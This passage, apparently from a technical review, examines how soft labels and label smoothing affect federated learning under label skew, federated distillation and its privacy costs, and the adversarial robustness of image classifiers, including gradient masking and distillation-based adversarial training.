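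Lee and colleagues call this forgetting, by analogy with networks that lose an old task while learning a new one. They measure it as the gap between a class's best accuracy in any earlier round and its final accuracy, averaged over classes. For FedAvg, the gap was 0.59 when each client had two single-class pieces of data and 0.26 when each had ten.

In *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024) confirmed that a client's accuracy on a class missing from its data can fall almost to zero during local training. They also found that a client's model often mistakes images from missing and rare classes for the classes most common in that client's data.

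### Changing the push while keeping hard labels

If the push itself causes the damage, weakening it should help even with hard labels. Two methods allow a rough test of this. FedRS, which Li, Song and colleagues later built into MAP, modifies the softmax so that the weights of missing classes move less. FedLC, the logit adjustment method, in the form Guo and colleagues give, removes missing classes from the softmax entirely, so their logits get no gradient.

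Guo and colleagues compared both with FedAvg and with two methods that use the global model as a teacher, FedNTD and their own FedVLS. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients with $\beta = 0.05$, which is severe skew, and all clients took part in every round. The table shows the global model's accuracy for three network types:

| Method | Treatment of missing classes | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 |
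|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Full push | 62.9% | 58.5% | 55.4% |
| FedRS | Weaker push | 63.2% | 57.5% | 66.9% |
| FedLC | No push | 57.3% | 48.9% | 55.4% |
| FedNTD | Global model as teacher for all classes except the labelled one | 68.7% | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| FedVLS | Global model as teacher for missing classes only, plus other changes | 75.7% | 68.3% | 68.8% |

Weakening the push made almost no difference on two of the networks and raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the third. Removing it lowered accuracy on two networks. The results changed again when each client held two pieces of sorted data. FedLC raised accuracy from 44.6% to 55.1%, while FedRS lowered it to 42.2%. FedLC also changes the loss for the classes a client does have, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the push. Still, if the push were the whole problem, these results should be much more consistent.

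*Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) suggests why removing the push on a missing class's weights can do harm. If those weights get no gradient while the rest of the network keeps changing, they no longer match the features the network produces. The paper therefore treats each missing class as if it had a small share of the client's data, which leaves a weak push in place.

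### Soft labels from the global model

The global model can provide the information that uniform smoothing lacks. It may give one image of a 3 a probability of 0.15 of being an 8 and another a much lower one. To reproduce both probabilities, the client's model has to keep some of the features that distinguish 3s from 8s, even though the client's data contain no 8s.

In ordinary distillation with equal weights and a temperature of 1, the effective target is the average of the hard label and the global model's output. If the global model gives a missing class a probability of 0.04, that class's target is 0.02. Averaging also lowers the target for the labelled class. If the global model gives a clearly written 3 only a 0.3 probability of being a 3, the client's target is 0.65, which limits what the client can learn from its own correct label.

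Lee and colleagues' federated not-true distillation (FedNTD) avoids this by leaving the labelled class out of the distillation term. The client removes that class's logit from both models, applies the softmax to the remaining logits, and penalises the difference between the resulting distributions. Suppose the global model gives an image labelled 3 probabilities of 0.80 for 3, 0.15 for 8 and 0.05 for 5. With 3 removed, the probabilities for 8 and 5 become 0.75 and 0.25. The client can raise its probability for 3 to 0.96 without a penalty from this term if it keeps 8 and 5 in the same three-to-one ratio, at about 0.03 and 0.01.

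Lee and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with five passes over the local data per round. They compared FedNTD with FedAvg and with SCAFFOLD, which corrects drift without changing the labels:

| Split | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | FedNTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces per client | 40.1% | 44.6% | 52.6% |
| Ten pieces per client | 64.9% | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| Dirichlet, $\beta = 0.05$ | 28.2% | 10.0% (failed) | 40.2% |
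| Dirichlet, $\beta = 0.5$ | 62.5% | 66.2% | 66.1% |

FedNTD helped most when the skew was severe. With milder skew, SCAFFOLD did about as well. FedNTD also reduced the forgetting measure on the two-piece split from 0.59 to 0.43. Accuracy still rose from 51.5% to 61.5% when all 100 clients took part in every round, so the benefit did not depend on partial participation. The gain over FedAvg varied with the length of local training and was about 6 points with one local pass, 12 with five and 4 with twenty.

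Ordinary distillation reached 46.2% on the two-piece split, about halfway between FedAvg and FedNTD. It keeps the probability of a missing class from dropping too far, while FedNTD lets that probability approach zero and preserves only the ratios among the unlabelled classes. FedNTD's better result counts against the idea that soft labels work by limiting this drop, and preserving the ratios probably matters more.

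Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why this should reduce client drift. They treat each client's gradient as a sum of class gradients weighted by the client's class shares, and assume that the class gradients are orthogonal and equally long. They divide the average squared length of the clients' gradients by the squared length of their mean. This ratio is 1 if the clients' gradients are identical and grows as they diverge. With ten equally common classes and two per client, it is 0.5/0.1 = 5. If each client adds an equally strong signal weighted towards the classes it lacks, the ratio falls to about 1.8. The calculation assumes that clients have correct gradients for classes they have never seen, but distillation provides only a substitute, computed on images of other classes.

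### When the global model is a poor teacher

A global model provides little useful information to clients after only a few rounds of training, and it may predict some classes poorly even later. *Learning Critically* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tracked accuracy by class on skewed CIFAR-10 data. On some classes, the global model was much less accurate than a client's own model, especially on the two classes most common in that client's data. A fixed distillation weight would pull the client's model towards the global model's worse predictions.

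FedSSD uses two checks on the global model to adjust how much clients learn from it. The server tests the global model on a separate labelled dataset and sends clients a matrix showing how reliable its outputs are for each class. Each client also checks how much probability the global model gives to the correct label on each of its own examples, and learns less from the global model where that probability is low. FedSSD therefore needs labelled data on the server, whereas FedNTD does not.

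Guo and colleagues instead restrict distillation to the classes a client lacks, where the client has nothing better to learn from. Their method, FedVLS, also uses FedLC's logit adjustment and a penalty on high logits for classes other than the labelled one. In the MobileNetV2 experiment, the adjustment alone gave 57.3%. Adding distillation raised this to 71.5%, adding the penalty instead raised it to 70.3%, and adding both raised it to 75.7%. The penalty uses no teacher or soft labels, yet it helped nearly as much as distillation. With milder skew ($\beta = 0.5$), the full method improved on FedAvg by only 1.2 points.

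A controlled test of label smoothing would train the same clients on the same skewed data, once with hard labels and once with smoothed ones. Such tests appear to be rare, and the main comparisons by Lee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues include many baselines but not smoothing. The case for plain smoothing under label skew therefore rests mostly on the gradient argument, which also shows the limits of smoothing.

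### Local self-regularisation

*Towards Federated Learning against Noisy Labels via Local Self-Regularization* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents FedLSR, a method that uses soft targets during local training to protect clients from wrong labels. FedLSR also performed well on skewed data, but its controlled test of skew included many wrong labels, so that test does not separate the two problems.

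A client using FedLSR predicts class probabilities for each image and for an altered copy, such as a slightly rotated one. It mixes the two predictions in random proportions, then squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Squaring and rescaling turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The client then compares this sharpened prediction with the original hard label. A separate loss term penalises disagreement between the predictions for the two versions of the image, so each serves as a soft target for the other.

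Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 100 clients. In the skewed version each client had five classes. They replaced labels either with random other classes or always with one particular wrong class:

| Wrong labels | Classes per client | FedAvg | FedAvg with FedLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, random | 10 | 35.9% | 82.7% |
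| 70%, random | 5 | 32.2% | 80.6% |
| 40%, one wrong class | 10 | 63.1% | 88.3% |
| 40%, one wrong class | 5 | 57.0% | 76.3% |

The gain under skew, from 32.2% to 80.6%, was only slightly larger than the gain when every client had all ten classes. With the other kind of wrong label, skew reduced the gain from 25 points to 19. FedLSR clearly helps with wrong labels, but these results cannot show whether it would help clients with skewed data and correct labels.

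The soft targets also contributed little of the gain. In the test with 70% random wrong labels and all ten classes per client, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 78.7% without the term that makes the two predictions agree, and to 41.5% without the mixed and sharpened predictions. Sharpening does not reverse the push on missing classes either, because their target in the main loss is still zero.

### Exchanging predictions instead of weights

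Apart from the gradient argument, soft labels are useful because they can turn unlabelled data into training data. A hospital may have thousands of scans that no doctor has labelled, and a model's predictions can serve as targets for them. In federated distillation, clients usually make predictions on a shared unlabelled dataset, the server combines them into one soft label per example, and the clients train on the result.

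Soft labels also let clients use different kinds of model. A server cannot average the weights of two networks with different layers, but it can average their predictions if both networks use the same classes.

An influential early method, FedDF, comes from *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (2020). *Training Heterogeneous Client Models using Knowledge Distillation in Serverless Federated Learning* (2024) gives the steps:

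1. Clients train on their own data and send their weights to the server.
2. The server averages the weights of clients that share an architecture, which gives one starting model per architecture.
3. The server runs all the clients' models on unlabelled data and trains each starting model to match their outputs, until its validation loss stabilises.
4. Each client receives the model for its architecture, and the next round begins.

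In FedDF, only the server trains on the ensemble's soft labels. The method accommodates different architectures, but it does not reduce communication because clients still send full weights. It needs little unlabelled data. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, 1% of an unlabelled ImageNet collection, about half as many images as a client's training set, gave reasonably good results. Accuracy dropped abruptly when the unlabelled images were very different from the training data.

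Methods that exchange only predictions can send far less data than methods that exchange model weights. Predictions for 10,000 shared images in ten classes take 100,000 numbers, less than a hundredth of the number of weights in a ResNet-18. The saving shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, the same images would require 10 million numbers, nearly as many as the model has weights.

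*Soft-Label Caching and Sharpening for Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (2025) presents SCARLET, a method that reduces communication further. The predictions for a shared image often change little between rounds, so the server and clients store its soft label and reuse it until it expires. In each round, they exchange new labels only for images without a stored label. If each label lasted five rounds, for example, clients would send about a fifth as many predictions. Storing labels for longer reduces communication more, but clients then train on labels from older models.

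SCARLET also sharpens the combined labels, which moves probability towards the most likely classes. Clients with skewed data often disagree, which tends to flatten the average. But sharpening can amplify a mistake. Suppose ten clients classify a shared image of a 5. Two have 5s in their data and give the correct class a probability of 0.9. The other eight have no 5s and give that class almost zero, and five of them give 0.8 to the digit 3. The average is 0.18 for 5 and 0.40 for 3. Squaring and rescaling these averages would raise the ratio of the wrong class to the correct one from about 2.2 to about 4.9.

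*FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting clients mark an ambiguous image as "unknown" instead of forcing them to choose a class. In the example, if all eight clients without 5s did this, the two that recognise the digit would decide the label. The paper reports that the method's advantage over earlier ones was greatest under severe skew.

### The privacy cost of sharing predictions

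Soft predictions reveal more about a client's model than hard ones. If one client gives an image probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and another gives it 0.99 and 0.01, both would send the same hard label, but their soft labels also show how confident each model is. Models are often more confident on examples they trained on, and membership inference attacks use this to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. In federated distillation, clients send predictions for shared images rather than private ones, which makes the attack less direct, but an attacker still learns more from each extra number about how the private data shaped the model.

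*Little is Enough* (2023) proposes sharing only hard labels for this reason. In its method, FedCT, clients label a shared unlabelled dataset and learn from one another's labels. Because they exchange only class names, one client can use a decision tree and another a neural network. The paper compares FedCT with FedMD, which shares soft labels but also needs a labelled public dataset, so a difference in their results would not show the effect of soft labels alone.

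*Selective Knowledge Sharing for Privacy-Preserving Federated Distillation without A Good Teacher* (2023) has a more direct comparison. It tests the same distillation method, Selective-FD, with hard and with soft predictions, on two skewed splits and on a split where every client has the same class mix:

| Dataset | Skewed split A, hard / soft | Skewed split B, hard / soft | Same mix, hard / soft |
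|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.9% / 94.7% | 86.8% / 96.3% | 98.6% / 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.4% / 75.3% | 75.6% / 77.3% | 86.9% / 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.2% / 81.0% | 81.1% / 85.4% | 85.9% / 86.1% |

When all clients have the same class mix, sharing hard predictions instead of soft ones lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the extra privacy barely affects accuracy. When the class mix differs between clients, accuracy falls by 0.8 to 9.5 points. This is good evidence that soft labels matter more when clients' data differ. However, it concerns predictions that clients exchange on shared images, and is only weak evidence about smoothing the labels of their private images.

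When a client creates and uses soft labels locally, as in label smoothing or FedNTD, it sends the server the same number of weights as in FedAvg and no predictions. The weights still depend on the client's private data and can reveal something about it, as they can with hard labels.

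## What soft labels do to adversarial examples in a single model

Most of the evidence on how soft labels affect adversarial robustness comes from single models trained in one place. Researchers have used it to argue both that soft labels make a model robust without adversarial training and that they improve adversarial training. The second claim holds up better, with gains of up to a few percentage points that survive strong attacks. Models trained with soft labels but no adversarial training resist weak attacks, but strong attacks defeat them almost completely.

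### The logit gap and the decision boundary

The smaller logit gap of soft labels could plausibly weaken attacks. A network that only has to produce small logits can use smaller weights, which would reduce the linear effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

But a smaller gap is also easier to close. Let $g(x) = z_c - z_k$ be the gap between the true class and some other class. The decision boundary between the two classes is where $g(x) = 0$. If the gap is roughly linear near the image, an attacker who can change every input value by up to $\varepsilon$ can reduce it by about $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x g \rVert_1$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The smallest budget that reaches the boundary is therefore

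$$d \approx \frac{g(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x g(x) \rVert_1}$$

If the gap is 10 and the sum of absolute gradients is 500, the boundary is 0.02 away, or about 5/255. Dividing all the network's logits by 5 reduces the gap to 2 and the gradient sum to 100, so the distance is still 0.02.

This holds without the linear approximation. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest on any input, so no decision changes and every adversarial example remains. Only the confidence changes. With ten classes and equal logits for the nine wrong ones, a gap of 10 between the largest logit and the others gives a confidence of 0.9996, and a gap of 2 gives 0.45.

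Soft labels move the boundary further away only if they shrink the gradient by a larger factor than they shrink the gap. The loss does not require this, because it depends only on the outputs for the training images, not on how quickly those outputs change nearby.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed the best-known defence based on soft labels, defensive distillation, in 2015. The teacher and the student have the same architecture, so the purpose is not to make a smaller network. The method has four steps:

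1. Train a network with its logits divided by a high temperature $T$.
2. Run the training images through it at the same temperature and keep the output probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network on these soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Discard the first network and use the second at a temperature of 1.

Researchers hoped that soft labels would prevent overfitting and, as a result, the "blind spots" that some blamed for adversarial examples. In early results, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

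Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks, one for each of the usual distance measures, and used them to find adversarial examples for 100% of images on distilled networks. They pointed out that distillation's failure as a defence is less surprising if adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour, which preventing overfitting would not remove.

The earlier attacks had failed because the temperature changed between steps 3 and 4. Suppose the second network, trained at $T = 100$, learns logits that differ by 5 after division by the temperature. Its raw logits then differ by 500. At $T = 1$, a wrong class gets a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the predicted class gets a probability of exactly 1. If the prediction is right, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit, $p_k - q_k$, is zero, and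 an attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in.

An attack that uses differences between logits avoids the problem because those differences do not vanish. Dividing the logits by 100 would also restore the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and these fooled the distilled network too. They recommend this transfer test for any proposed defence.

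### Label smoothing without adversarial training

Defensive distillation leaves a network with a much wider logit gap than usual, whereas label smoothing narrows the gap. Researchers have claimed that smoothing makes networks robust too. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported better accuracy under FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. The tests covered several datasets and kinds of network, and included variants of smoothing that spread the extra probability unevenly, for example by giving it to the second most likely class. All four attacks rely on the gradients of the model under attack, so these results can't rule out the kind of failure that made defensive distillation look strong.

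*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested smoothing against a wider range of attacks. The initial gains were large. On MNIST, smoothing raised accuracy under FGSM from 0% to 99.0%. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 75.1%, while natural accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

These results required extreme smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the networks resisted PGD noticeably only when the smoothing weight exceeded 0.3, and the effect peaked at 0.9. With ten classes, a smoothing weight of 0.9 gives the true class a target of 0.19 and every other class 0.09. The logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with about −5 to 15 with hard labels. A network that fits these smoothed labels exactly is very poorly calibrated, because it has a confidence of 0.19 in predictions that are right about 95% of the time.

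Fu and colleagues compared this network with one that had standard adversarial training on hard labels. Both were large image classifiers for CIFAR-10, and the budget was 8/255 throughout:

| Attack | Smoothing only | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.2% | 51.1% |
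| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| Output-diversified starts, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.1% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

MultiTargeted targets a different wrong class on each restart. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically. The output-diversified attack starts from points where the network's logits vary widely. It reduced the smoothed network's accuracy from 94.7% to 0.15%, but it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about two percentage points more than 20-step PGD did.

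To explain the apparent robustness, Fu and colleagues drew a simple one-dimensional example in which smoothing moves the decision boundary further from the image. This can't be the general explanation, because in their own results the last two attacks found adversarial examples for nearly every image within the same budget, which means the boundary was still close.

Smaller logits can't be the whole explanation either. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so if the attack's loss is the difference between two logits, shrinking all logits by the same factor leaves the attack's steps unchanged. Fu and colleagues ran PGD with such a loss, and the smoothed network still had 74.1% accuracy. Smoothing must therefore have changed the directions of the gradients around the images as well as their size. Fu and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks get stuck at poor local optima, but say they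 do not know why smoothing causes this.

They still suggest label smoothing as a quick defence that takes little compute, for cases where little protection is needed. The transfer result is a strong argument against this, because an attacker who has never seen the smoothed network can train an ordinary one on similar data, run PGD on it, and use the results to fool the smoothed network on most images.

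### Signs of gradient masking

Both defences are cases of gradient masking, in which an attack fails because its gradients are uninformative, although adversarial examples exist. Several results suggest it:

- **An iterative attack succeeds less often than a one-step attack with the same budget.** PGD can reach any image that FGSM can, so extra steps should not make it much weaker. The smoothed network had 67.2% accuracy under FGSM but 74.8% under 20-step PGD. In a federated experiment with ten clients, Dang and colleagues reported 51.5% under FGSM and 77% under PGD.
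- **Accuracy rises when the attack takes more, smaller steps.** Going from 10 steps to 20, with each step half as long, raised the smoothed network's accuracy by almost 11 points. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by one point.
- **Transferred examples work better than a direct attack.** A direct attacker knows the network's weights and should do at least as well as someone who attacks a substitute.
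- **The starting point matters a great deal.** With the Carlini-Wagner attack, the smoothed network had 37.8% accuracy when the search started at the original image and 8.5% when it started at a black image. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 43.1% and 42.1%.
- **Accuracy stays well above zero when the budget is huge.** An attacker who can change every pixel completely can replace the image with one from another class.
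- **Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Random search does not use gradients, so masking does not affect it.

Any of these signs is a reason to try stronger attacks. Their absence does not prove that a model is robust.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, has become a common standard because it makes many of these failures less likely. It combines four attacks that need no tuning, and it counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients.

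The second Auto-PGD loss addresses the scaling problem. It divides the difference between the true class's logit and the highest wrong one by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying or dividing all logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged.

Fu and colleagues used only the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD but labelled the result AutoAttack. The full AutoAttack set could only have lowered the smoothed network's 6.9%.

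### Why adversarial training might need soft labels

Adversarial training has a problem called robust overfitting. As training continues, the model classifies more and more of the adversarial training examples correctly, but its robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls. Researchers therefore often keep the weights from the peak instead of the final ones.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces this decline to training examples that a model cannot learn to classify robustly from general features, so it memorises their noise patterns instead. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels of only these unlearnable examples. The model still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on them during training, so it must have memorised them. Its robust test accuracy also rose and fell as it did with correct labels. Shuffling some of the learnable examples' labels had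 a very different effect. Correct labels on the unlearnable examples therefore seem to contribute almost nothing to robustness.

Hard labels probably make this memorisation worse, because they keep pushing the model to fit even the examples it can't learn properly. Uniform smoothing helps only slightly, since with ten classes and a smoothing weight of 0.1, the target probability for the correct class is still 0.91. Much less certain labels on difficult images would reduce that pressure more.

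A hard label may also be the wrong target for a perturbed image. With hard labels, adversarial training requires a probability of 1 for the original class at every point within the budget. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are 0.05 apart under $L_\infty$, and the budget is 8/255, or 0.031. Some images lie within the budget of both, so the hard labels require a probability of 1 for both "cat" and "dog", although the best prediction is 0.5 for each.

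Photographs of different classes are usually further apart than this, so outright contradictions should be uncommon. The more general problem is that an attack adds features of another class to the image, and a hard label treats those features as absent. *LTD* (2021) makes this argument, stating that hard labels fail to represent features from several classes.

### Label smoothing in adversarial training

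*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2020) tested many training details, including label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, smoothing weights of about 0.1 to 0.2 raised robust accuracy by only roughly half a point to one point under strong attacks, including AutoAttack, without lowering natural accuracy. Larger weights could reduce robustness. This is a fair test of smoothing because the models differ only in their labels.

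In another experiment, smoothing lowered robust accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) added unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set and used a classifier to label them. Some of the classifier's labels were wrong, so the paper smoothed them to try to limit the damage, while the original images kept their hard labels. The drop in robust accuracy had no clear relation to the amount of smoothing. One likely reason for the drop is that smoothing does not correct a wrong label.

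Gradient masking can also occur within adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows this with Mask-AT, an adversarial training method designed to mask gradients through label smoothing. The model had high natural accuracy and appeared more robust under PGD, but the apparent gain came largely from masking. A higher PGD score after adding smoothing is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially if the smoothing weight is large.

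Dang and colleagues also combined adversarial training with a smoothing weight of 0.05, first in a single model and later in a federated system. Their single-model results on CIFAR-10 do not show what the soft labels contributed, because they varied the training examples, the network, the learning rate and the test noise but not the labels. Training on PGD examples gave 47.1% accuracy under FGSM. Adding Gaussian noise to both the training and the test images raised this to 65.4%. The same setup with the official ResNet-18 instead of their modified version gave 44.8%.

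The noise also makes the 65.4% hard to compare with other results. Dang and colleagues add it to the adversarial images before classification to disrupt the perturbation. An attacker who knows about the noise can average gradients over many noisy copies and find a perturbation that works despite it. Part of the 18-point gain may therefore come from a weaker attack. Dang and colleagues note that stronger attacks have overcome other defences based on randomness.

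### Soft labels from a robust teacher

A teacher that has itself had adversarial training can provide different soft labels for each image. Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), by Zi and colleagues, replaces every hard label with the teacher's output. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ its adversarial version, the student minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^t(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^t(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

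Here $p^t$ is the teacher's output, $p$ is the student's, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the adversarial image. Both terms use the teacher's prediction for the original image as the target. The attack that creates $x'$ also uses this soft label, because it searches for the perturbation that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's prediction.

Suppose the teacher assigns an image probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The student learns to give about the same probabilities for the attacked image as for the original. Its confidence that the attacked image is a cat should approach 0.7, while hard labels would push it towards 1.

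*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) compares RSLAD with other methods, including TRADES, under AutoAttack. TRADES trains on hard labels for original images and penalises the model when its prediction changes under attack, so it already uses the model's own prediction as a soft target for the adversarial image. AdaAD is like RSLAD but also uses the teacher's prediction for the adversarial image.

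| Method | Natural accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.0% | 49.3% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 81.5% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| RSLAD | 82.9% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaAD | 84.7% | 53.8% | 50.9% | 24.7% |

Under AutoAttack, RSLAD scored 4.8 points higher than standard adversarial training and 3.1 points higher than TRADES. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain. RSLAD scored only 2.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, about the same drop as standard adversarial training, and FGSM was weaker than PGD against all four methods, as expected.

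Despite the average gain, RSLAD and AdaAD were slightly less accurate than TRADES on each method's worst class. FRL, a method designed to make accuracy more even across classes, reached 28.1% on its worst class but averaged only 46.5% under AutoAttack. The 2025 method is meant to narrow the differences between classes by giving them different distillation temperatures, so that some get softer labels than others. Its creators argue that adjusting labels is less prone to overfitting than giving some examples more weight.

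These comparisons do not isolate the effect of soft labels, because the students also learn from a separate robust network. A better control would train another student on the same teacher's predictions converted to hard labels. Comparing the two students would show how much of the gain comes from the teacher's choice of class and how much comes from the probabilities it gives the other classes.

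A robust teacher does not always help the student. If the student can't learn certain examples robustly and the teacher is very confident on them, the teacher's soft labels are nearly the same as hard labels. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, this should lead the student to memorise those examples. A teacher's confidence on difficult examples may therefore matter as much as its own robust accuracy.

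Distillation can also cause gradient masking if the temperature changes between training and use, as in defensive distillation. *LTD* proposes low-temperature distillation to avoid this. The teacher produces its labels at a relatively low temperature, and the student's temperature stays fixed, so the student's logits do not become hundreds of times larger in use.

### Soft labels from the model's own predictions

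Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and training a robust teacher first takes even more. *Soften to Defend* (2024) does without the teacher by deriving soft labels from the model as it trains. The method, self-guided label refinement, smooths the hard label and then mixes in the model's predictions, so that similar classes get more probability than unrelated ones.

Predictions change a lot during training, so the method uses an exponential moving average, and one unusual prediction has little effect on the label. Each update combines the previous average with the newest prediction. For example, if the average for "cat" is 0.60, the new prediction is 0.80, and the previous average has a weight of 0.9, the updated average is 0.62.

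Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR) averages the model's weights over time and uses the averaged model as the teacher. It builds on the observations that robust models tend to be uncertain on examples they misclassify, and that their output distributions are similar for an image and its adversarial version. Hard labels encourage neither property, so ADR trains the model to match its prediction for an attacked image to the teacher's prediction for the original. This should keep the model's confidence low on difficult attacked images.

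The temperature starts high and falls during training, because early predictions are unreliable. ADR also keeps the correct class the most probable one in the target. Suppose the averaged model gives a cat image 0.3 cat, 0.6 dog and 0.1 fox. With a weight of 0.9 on this prediction and 0.1 on the hard label, the target would be 0.37 cat and 0.54 dog, so the model would learn the wrong class. ADR reduces the prediction's weight by the 0.3 difference between dog and cat, to 0.6. The target becomes 0.58 cat, 0.36 dog and 0.06 fox.

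This safeguard relies on the given label being right. If someone mislabelled an image of a dog as a cat, ADR keeps "cat" as the most likely class.

### Labels that depend on the attack

A fixed smoothing weight gives a clear image and a heavily perturbed one the same target confidence. *Secure machine learning against adversarial samples at test time* (Lin, Njilla and Xiong, 2022) instead makes the label depend on the perturbation limit. For example, with ten classes, the true class might get 0.8 and the others about 0.022 each at one limit, with different values at another. The model does not receive the limit as an input, so it can adjust its confidence only if it can recognise from the image how strong the perturbation is.

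Dang and colleagues report that this method reached 47% accuracy under FGSM, 78% under Carlini-Wagner and 36% under DeepFool on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.4%, 81% and 83% for their own method with fixed smoothing. (Their 2025 paper gives the earlier FGSM result as 18.41%, but that is the difference between the two methods.) The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the labels, because Dang and colleagues also changed the network and added noise.

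Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, by Stutz and colleagues, goes much further. It uses a smoothing weight that grows with the size of the perturbation $\delta$:

$$\alpha(\delta) = 1 - \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

The exponent $\rho$ controls how quickly the label becomes uniform. With $\rho = 10$ and ten classes, the targets are:

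| Perturbation as a share of the budget | Smoothing weight | True class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.065 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.094 |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At half the budget, the model should already be almost completely uncertain. The purpose is to detect attacked images rather than classify them correctly. In use, the model rejects any input if its confidence is below a threshold. Ideally, confidence also stays low on larger perturbations and other kinds of attack not used in training. Standard adversarial training, by contrast, gives no reason to expect good predictions outside its budget.

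Ordinary robust accuracy understates the robustness of such a model because it counts every wrong prediction, even one the model would reject. But an attack that looks only for wrong predictions may overstate it by stopping at one with low confidence. A fair test has to search for wrong predictions with confidence above the threshold and also report how many unmodified images the model rejects.

Qin and colleagues (2020) vary smoothing to improve calibration. They found that models tend to be over-confident on images that they misclassify after a small perturbation. Their method measures how large a perturbation each training image can withstand, groups the images by this vulnerability, and chooses a smoothing weight for each group so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out images. More vulnerable groups generally need more smoothing.

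This improves calibration on unmodified images and does not require adversarial training. But the model does not train on attacked images, so no target controls its confidence after an attack moves an image across the decision boundary. The model may assign an appropriately low confidence of 0.6 to "cat" for a vulnerable cat image, yet still confidently predict "dog" for the adversarial version.

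## Adversarial training with soft labels across clients

In federated adversarial training, each client attacks its own copy of the model, trains on the resulting images and sends its weights to the server, which averages them as usual. Dang and colleagues added label smoothing at every client and reported high robust accuracy. They aimed to outperform the same training with hard labels, but neither of their papers reports that comparison, and their method also changes the network, adds noise and gives the clients shared data. A few other federated experiments come closer to isolating the effect of soft targets, and the clearest find a difference of about one percentage point, which does not always favour soft targets.

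Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) took what they describe in *FAT* as the first known steps in federated adversarial training, using hard labels on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *CalFAT* that a client in this method perturbs only part of its data and trains on the rest unchanged, mainly to keep training stable. Shah and colleagues (2021) followed with FedDynAT, which changes how the server combines the models when clients' data differ and communication is limited. Dang and colleagues note that both groups saw natural and robust accuracy drop well below the level of centralised training.

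### How label skew weakens robustness

Label skew affects which attacks a client's model learns to resist. If a client holds only 3s and 7s, local training lowers the logit for 5, and it becomes harder for PGD to turn a 3 into a 5. Most of the client's adversarial examples therefore turn 3s into 7s or 7s into 3s, so the model gets very little training on the boundary between 3 and 5. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but ten clients with two classes each hold both classes for at most ten of those pairs. A client with a single class has no boundary to learn, because a model that always predicts that class is perfectly robust on the client's data.

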